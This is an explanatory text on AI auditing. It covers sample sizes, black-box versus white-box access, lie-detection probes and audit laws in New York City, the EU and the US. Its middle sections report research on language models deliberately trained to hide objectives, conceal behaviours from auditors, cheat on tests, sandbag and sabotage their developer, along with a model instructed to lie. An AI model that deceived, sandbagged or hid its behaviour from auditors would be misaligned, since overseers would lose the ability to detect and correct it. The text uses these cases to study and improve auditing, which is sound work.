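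## What an auditor can establish with a given level of access

An auditor who can run unlimited applications through a lender's model still has to decide how many to run and what finding no problems would show. She also has to decide whether the outputs are enough or she also needs the model's internal values, its training data or the company's records.

### How many tests a clean result takes

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the auditor sets this chance to 5 per cent:

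(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs n tests and none fails, she can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, she needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. A chatbot that fails just under once in 10,000 conversations could still give dangerous advice almost 100 times a day if it holds a million conversations a day.

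Comparing two groups also takes more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose the lender approves 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 25 per cent from another. The number of applications the auditor needs from each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 applications per group, she would detect it about one time in eight. If the gap were half as large, she would need about four times as many applications.

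Cen and Alur point out that when an audit is designed as a statistical test, its starting assumption works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The choice of assumption matters most when there is little evidence. Twenty clean conversations do very little to clear the chatbot's developer, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. But a comparison of 20 applications per group starts from the assumption that the lender treats both groups equally, and very probably will not overturn it.

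Both calculations hold only for the kind of inputs the auditor samples. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses every tenant with a steady salary in the factory's district, and these people make up 1 in 50,000 applicants. A random sample of 30,000 applications has a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. The auditor would then correctly report an error rate below 1 in 10,000 without detecting these refusals. A few dozen applications from the group would expose the problem, but she would need a reason to test that group. Random sampling also doesn't represent people who attack a chatbot, since they search for the rare inputs that make it fail. The calculations also assume that the system behaves the same way in the audit as in use, but an audited company can sometimes influence what the auditor sees.

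### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't learn enough from outputs alone. Black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are relevant. A failing input proves that a problem exists, but no finite number of queries can rule out problems without further assumptions. The 3/*n* rule, for example, depends on the assumption that the tests resemble real use.

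An auditor with white-box access can use the model's gradients to calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, instead of trying changes blindly. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed as white-box attacks on openly available models. An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

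Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. They consider a chatbot that might tailor its answers to users' politics. A black-box tester can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only in the conversations she thinks to try. If no classifier could distinguish the two groups from the model's internal values, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. But a capable language model's internal values almost certainly encode what a user has just said, so a classifier would succeed, and the auditor would still not know whether that information affects the answers.

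Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the finished model. The training data, the training procedure or the model's general design can't establish how the finished model behaves, because the same data and method can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Querying tests the finished model directly, much as a crash test does a car. Auditors can also use the same test across many companies, and it still works after a developer changes the model's design.

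Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, as one of their examples shows. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the software's objective could have asked about the fivefold weight much earlier.

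Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both groups want auditors to have at least black-box access, and both accept that it is sometimes not enough. Cen and Alur would add further access when a particular test requires it, but they think auditors often do not need access to the whole development process. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny. The papers also focus on different systems. Cen and Alur's main case is hiring software, where the auditor wants to know how the system treats groups of applicants, while many of Casper and colleagues' examples concern language models with rare and dangerous failures.

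Companies object to deeper access because it could expose trade secrets, personal data in the training records, or weights that a thief could misuse. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Black-box access also carries risks, since outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out features of a model, extract training data and train copies.

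Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at its offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do, and employees may be the greater risk because competitors recruit them. The remote option still needs work because an auditor could use some of the model's internal values to reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to decide which requests to allow.

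### Measuring the value of access, data and compute

Researchers can measure how much each step of access improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of these three resources. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final output. Higher levels added its raw score and then the values in its hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or conversations available to the auditor. Compute was the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to make the judgement the audit requires. The researchers trained probes 64 times with each combination of resources, varying the random choices involved.

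They applied this method to three tasks:

- **Fairness gap:** The probe estimates how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups, |E[*f* | group 1] − E[*f* | group 0]|. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, so that the gaps varied widely.
- **Substituted answers:** The developer reports either the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a similar case with the opposite outcome, and the probe has to tell which. This task used 1,500 small classifiers.
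- **Lies:** The probe judges whether a language model's reply is a lie. The researchers used existing conversations with versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In one, Llama had instructions to deceive, and when the user asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it replied that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine.

For substituted answers and lies, the measure is the AUC, as in the tests of the sepsis models. Here it shows how well the probe separates dishonest answers from honest ones, and 0.5 again means chance.

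| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted answers (AUC) | Adds about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUC) | One hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further one 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

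Access beyond the model's outputs matters little for measuring the fairness gap, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those outputs. The number of cases the auditor has is the main limit on her estimate. More compute appears to help partly because of how the experiment was designed. With 100 queries, the probe receives 5,450 numbers, most of them distances between pairs of cases, and the smallest probes must pass these through layers only one or two units wide. An auditor can calculate the gap without a probe by subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's.

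Whether the probe could detect substituted answers depended on its level of access. When the probe had only yes-or-no predictions, its AUC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of data and compute, because either answer could be genuine. Access to the raw score improved detection, as did access to the hidden layers nearest the output and nearest the input. The task was deliberately hard, using substitutes about which the model was similarly confident. Without this matching, the raw score was enough for nearly perfect detection. A real auditor might also be able to pose as an ordinary customer, submit the same application and compare the answers, a black-box check that the experiment did not include.

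Lie detection also improved greatly with more access, but almost all of the gain came from a single hidden layer near the output. The size of the gain depended on the language model. With only the text of the reply and a small probe, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so full access could improve detection much less for Gemma. A rule about how much access auditors need might therefore be wrong for one model if it is based on tests of another.

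With all the training data and full access, the lie detectors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. These included pretending not to know an answer when a user announces harmful intent, and deliberately choosing a wrong option for such a user. On deliberately wrong options, the detectors did no better than chance for Llama and Mistral. More training examples often made the detectors slightly worse on new kinds of lies, at least when they had access to hidden layers.

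One likely reason is that the probes learned to detect the instruction to deceive. The researchers did not give the probes its text, but they recorded the model's internal values with the instruction in place, so traces of it could remain in the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The large benefit of hidden layers may therefore not extend to a model that lies without being told to.

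### Trading one resource for another

If a company refuses one kind of access, an auditor may be able to ask for something else instead. Goyal and colleagues look for combinations of resources that give equally good results. The following averages for the four language models, all with the largest probe, show how this works for lie detection:

| What the probe sees | 100 conversations | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
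|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| The above and four more hidden layers | 0.942 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

A probe given word probabilities and 560 conversations does about as well as one given only the text and 1,800 conversations. A probe given five hidden layers and 560 conversations does as well as one given a single hidden layer and 3,000 conversations. A company that wants to reveal one hidden layer instead of five could therefore offer the auditor about five times as many conversations.

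On average, more conversations did not make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layer, the AUC was 0.904, below the 0.924 that probes reached with one hidden layer and only 100 conversations. For Mistral, however, the extra data did compensate. The dataset may also understate the value of more data, because it has fewer than 500 distinct statements and the largest samples mostly add further replies to statements already included.

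A lender and its auditor might agree on access more easily if they base it on what the auditor wants to find out. If she only wants to compare approval rates, the lender can keep its model's weights secret and let her submit 2,500 applications. If she suspects that the lender is not reporting the model's real answers, submitting more applications through the same channel would not settle the matter. She would need access to the model's internal values or an independent way to query it.

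These estimates of the trade-offs are rough. Each small classifier has five inputs and 865 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 60,601 in even the modest loan network. The language models are realistic in size, but the probes needed hundreds of conversations already labelled honest or dishonest, which a real auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues also note that a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

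### Searching for planted flaws

In all three tasks, the auditor knows what to look for. Auditing without a specific suspicion is harder, but black-box queries can still work when the model is small and the flaw is large. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump at a certain age or blood pressure.

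OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. Its instructions were to list problems, with no mention of a planted flaw. It could send the model any patient data but saw only the raw score that came back. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and an audit typically took 16 minutes. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing what kinds of flaw to expect. In a small comparison on two neural networks, access to the weights hardly changed how accurately GPT-6 Astra described them.

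GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported about 11 checkable problems per audit, and 60 per cent of them failed Liu and Yang's check. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Someone would have to sort the real problems from the rest. The planted flaws were also large, each affecting 6 to 13 per cent of patients and cutting their predicted odds of a bad outcome by almost two-thirds. Finding them is little evidence that GPT-6 Astra could find a flaw that affects one applicant in 50,000.

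Language models are harder to audit because they accept almost any text and can learn to conceal what they do. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested auditors by training a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of doing what users wanted, and to hide this objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

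The game is weak evidence for white-box access, though it is often cited as support. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with queries alone. The game also does not show whether access to weights or training data mattered more. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that hid their abilities during tests.

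Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers trained every version not to disclose its behaviour when asked.

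The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without internal access. This tool used a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside its usual chat format.

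White-box tools helped less and sometimes did harm. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool was meant to make the model more honest by changing its internal values. The model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. Another tool correctly pointed towards programming tests when the hidden behaviour was cheating on them, but the auditor did not draw the right conclusion. AuditBench therefore partly measures how well a small language model uses the tools, and an expert might get more out of them. It also did not give its auditor the training data, which may have been decisive in the 2025 game.

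Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, suggest a more general reason why results about white-box tools conflict: internal access adds nothing if a model explains its own behaviour accurately. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others.

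When the models explained themselves correctly, the auditor did at least as well by asking for the explanation as with any white-box tool. When they gave false explanations or none, attribution methods based on gradients improved its predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal measurement can help an ideal auditor:

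gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the information that the measurement provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from queries and explanations. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the accuracy of the auditor's predictions can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero. By this reasoning, white-box access is most useful when an auditor has reason to distrust a model's explanations of its own behavior.

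What an auditor can establish also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested audits of medical language models with planted biases. It reports that all three of its white-box methods helped uncover racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow extra training used to plant flaws changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model, so flaws that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the flawed model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to natural behaviour.

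Some samples are also very small. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit methods on three models they had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and raised no alarm about two harmless models. This is encouraging, but by the exact version of the 3/*n* calculation, three successes are compatible with an audit that misses up to 63 per cent of such saboteurs. The test also included no models that had learned to hide their sabotage.

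## What laws requiring audits or explanations have produced

In most of the experiments with planted flaws, auditors could search for whatever seemed wrong, whereas laws that require audits usually specify what to measure, who must commission the audit and what follows from a bad result. New York City's law on hiring software is the best documented of these laws, because academics, civil liberties researchers and state officials have each checked what it produced.

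### One ratio for each group

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers in New York City that use software to score, rank or select candidates for a job or a promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

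The main result of the audit is an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group (30 per cent) and 30 of 150 in another (20 per cent). The second group's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

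US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer whose audit gives 0.67 meets the audit requirement by publishing the figure and may keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city hoped that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and that employers would therefore want better ones.

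The ratio is a crude measure because it ignores sample size. Selecting 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 3 of 15 from the other also gives 0.67, but so few cases provide almost no evidence of a real difference. With the larger numbers, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The ratio also ignores who deserved to be selected. The US health-needs software was biased against Black patients, but it selected them at a higher rate than White patients, so Black patients' impact ratio would have been a perfect 1.

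Much of the rest is up to the auditor. Cen and Alur note that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software, so they and their auditors usually cannot inspect the vendor's model or training data.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

Five months after the law took effect, hardly any employers seemed to have published an audit report or a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

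This does not mean that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping the results private to limit its legal risk.
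- It sends the notice to candidates by email or post, which the law allows.
- It has posted the documents where people can hardly find them.

Only some of these possibilities are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that visibly comply, but they do not know how many are required to.

The law's definition of a tool causes much of the difficulty. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a bank and a retailer lease the same software. The bank gives the software's score 60 per cent of the weight in its decision, while the retailer gives it 30 per cent and an interview 40 per cent. Only the bank needs an audit, though an applicant sees the same online form at both. Of the 26 employers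 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private, since a published ratio of 0.67 could help someone sue them. The fine for one violation could reach $547,500 in a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly good results, though the researchers say their data cannot prove that employers did so.

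Gerchick and colleagues later compiled a larger collection, with quite different results. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports published up to November 2024, which contained 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. About 2.3 per cent of the ratios in the earlier study were low, and its 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one among 30 would be

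1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

This is only a rough check, because low ratios probably cluster in certain tools. But if half of the published audits contain a low ratio, employers are publishing some unfavourable results. The unpublished audits may still be worse.

### What the published audits tested

Some of the published figures had little to do with how the tools treat real applicants. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function instead of the tool, so the scores could not reveal any bias in the tool. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

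Audits based on real data also had problems. The law lets employers that use the same product pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results for the video-interview company HireVue's tools in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others. If Pfizer sets a higher pass mark than JetBlue, the tools may affect each group differently at the two companies, and the shared figures would not show this.

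Missing information about race and sex is a more serious weakness, and it affected 83 per cent of the audits. Auditors leave out applicants who did not state their group. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for each group. If a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then

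*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the earlier example had 50 more applicants whose group is unknown. If all 50 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would be 30 of 200, or 15 per cent. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 80 of 200, or 40 per cent. With the first group's rate fixed at 30 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.33.

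By this method, the true value of 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent.

Some companies nevertheless described their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor claimed that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, which leaves readers who trust the verdict worse informed than if they had seen no audit. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

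### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its audit law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence, data and methods.

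The department relied mainly on complaints, but the Comptroller's staff found that complaining was difficult. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one case the operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer allegedly breaking the law. Few applicants would have known what to complain about anyway, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score.

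The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. However, their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

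The gap between one problem and 17 is strong evidence that the department checked poorly. It is not evidence about employers in general, because the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had already published an audit. Nobody has investigated the far larger number of companies that published nothing.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

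### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Its strictest rules, which include annual audits, apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population uses each month, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audits will therefore cover ChatGPT as well.

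Each company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor checks dozens of duties, from readable terms of service to the assessment of "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to public debate. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company must publish the report.

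The auditors appear strict, judging by their overall opinions. Every report in the first round, in 2024, included negative conclusions except Wikipedia's, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, the accounting firm KPMG, itself one of the auditors, counted 19 of the 21 published reports as negative overall. Of the other two, Snapchat's was positive with comments and the pornography site Stripchat's was fully positive.

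Most of the severe findings concern paperwork and deadlines. In the second round, companies most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their complaint about illegal content and how to challenge the decision. KPMG puts the failure rate at 43 per cent, or nine of the 21 reports.

The auditors were much less critical on systemic risks, where the law is most ambitious. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte or KPMG. Most conclusions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X received a negative one. The auditors mainly checked that a company had a documented procedure and had linked each risk it identified to some countermeasure. For example, they advised Google Search, Booking.com and AliExpress to write clearer policies on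 when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any existing feature should have had its own assessment.

The auditors also avoided judging the algorithms that choose what users see. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the service's algorithmic systems, saying that algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms. EY did inspect documentation and code to confirm that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched what YouTube tells the public, but this check does not show how the recommendations affect people.

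Auditors also often let the company define the standard. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, so EY tested Facebook against Meta's own reading of vague terms. For example, Meta defined handling an appeal "without undue delay" as doing so within 72 hours. The law also requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay switched on, but Holznagel found no mention of the problem in EY's audit. The disclosed definitions are still useful because outsiders can now argue about whether 72 hours is reasonable.

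Other reviews also found problems with the quality of the audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found serious difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' published data. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at audits of eight platforms' duty to let influencers label paid posts. The auditors had apparently understood the duty differently and tested it with different rigour, yet all eight platforms passed.

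Some of this caution is understandable, because the duties are new, nobody has settled what an adequate risk assessment looks like, and an auditor who guesses wrong may be sued. Withholding a conclusion whenever the Commission is investigating the same duty is harder to defend. The auditors argue that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. In the first round, this practice left Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress without a conclusion on systemic risks. It also prevents anyone from testing the audits by comparing an auditor's judgement with what the Commission later finds.

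X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded despite an open Commission investigation that X had failed to assess how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to act on these findings, partly because the Commission might disagree with them. It then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. The timing of the change looks bad, though companies may have good reasons to change auditors and some EU audit rules require it. Albert reports that the Commission has not said whether auditors may skip duties under investigation.

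A negative audit opinion does not force a company to change. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years in a row, and how the company again refuses to verify ages across its site. Only the Commission can compel change, and it has fined X €120 million and AliExpress €550 million. KPMG traces the first 15 investigations to companies' answers to the Commission's own requests for information. It is unclear how much the audits contributed to these fines and investigations.

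### Rights to an explanation

Audit laws require a review of a system as a whole, but EU law also gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this required, until the EU Court of Justice answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

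A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision refused to enforce it, and the dispute eventually reached the EU court.

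The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically put trade secrets first.

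This would help the nurse if her lender were in the EU. A statement that the model would have approved her at a typical address would tell her what to dispute, whereas a file of 60,601 numbers would not. The company would also have to describe the procedure it actually applied, which amounts to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. The nurse cannot check the explanation herself, so to enforce that requirement, someone with access to the model would have to rerun it with a different postcode.

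The GDPR right has a gap when a human makes the final decision. The Court of Justice partly closed it in 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by letting people ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if an employee made it. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness.

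Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment a few days earlier postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its start date appears to stand. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the lender owes no explanation under the Act before then. The nurse could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

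Even a good explanation goes only to the person who asked for it. The nurse would learn that her postcode counted against her, but not that it had also counted against hundreds of her neighbours, unless they asked for their own explanations and compared them with hers.

### New audit laws in the United States

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that deal mainly with AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that a state agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for these organizations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. *Newsom signs legislation establishing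 framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the law also sets rules for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. California has in effect started by regulating auditors, whereas New York City first required audits and left auditors to work out their own methods. Regulating auditors first seems better for audit quality, given what some of New York's auditors produced, but it is unclear whether companies will volunteer to be audited. Much also depends on the standards, which the working groups have yet to write.

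In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent third-party audit every year. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results. It is too recent to have a track record. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors, and legislators may see a bill in early 2027.

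Another approach is to ban discriminatory results directly. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to notify people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer cannot comply by publishing a ratio of 0.67, but someone still has to discover the discrimination and prove it.

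Congress had not passed a general requirement for AI audits by early December 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed and would override some state laws. After the draft leaked in October, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A federal law of that kind could weaken the state rules before anyone knows whether they work.

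### Whether anyone was treated better

An employer can improve its published figures without helping the people the law is meant to protect. In the example with a ratio of 0.67, the tool selected 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 30 of 150 from the other. If the employer selects ten fewer people from the first group and still selects 30 from the second, the rates become 25 and 20 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.8.

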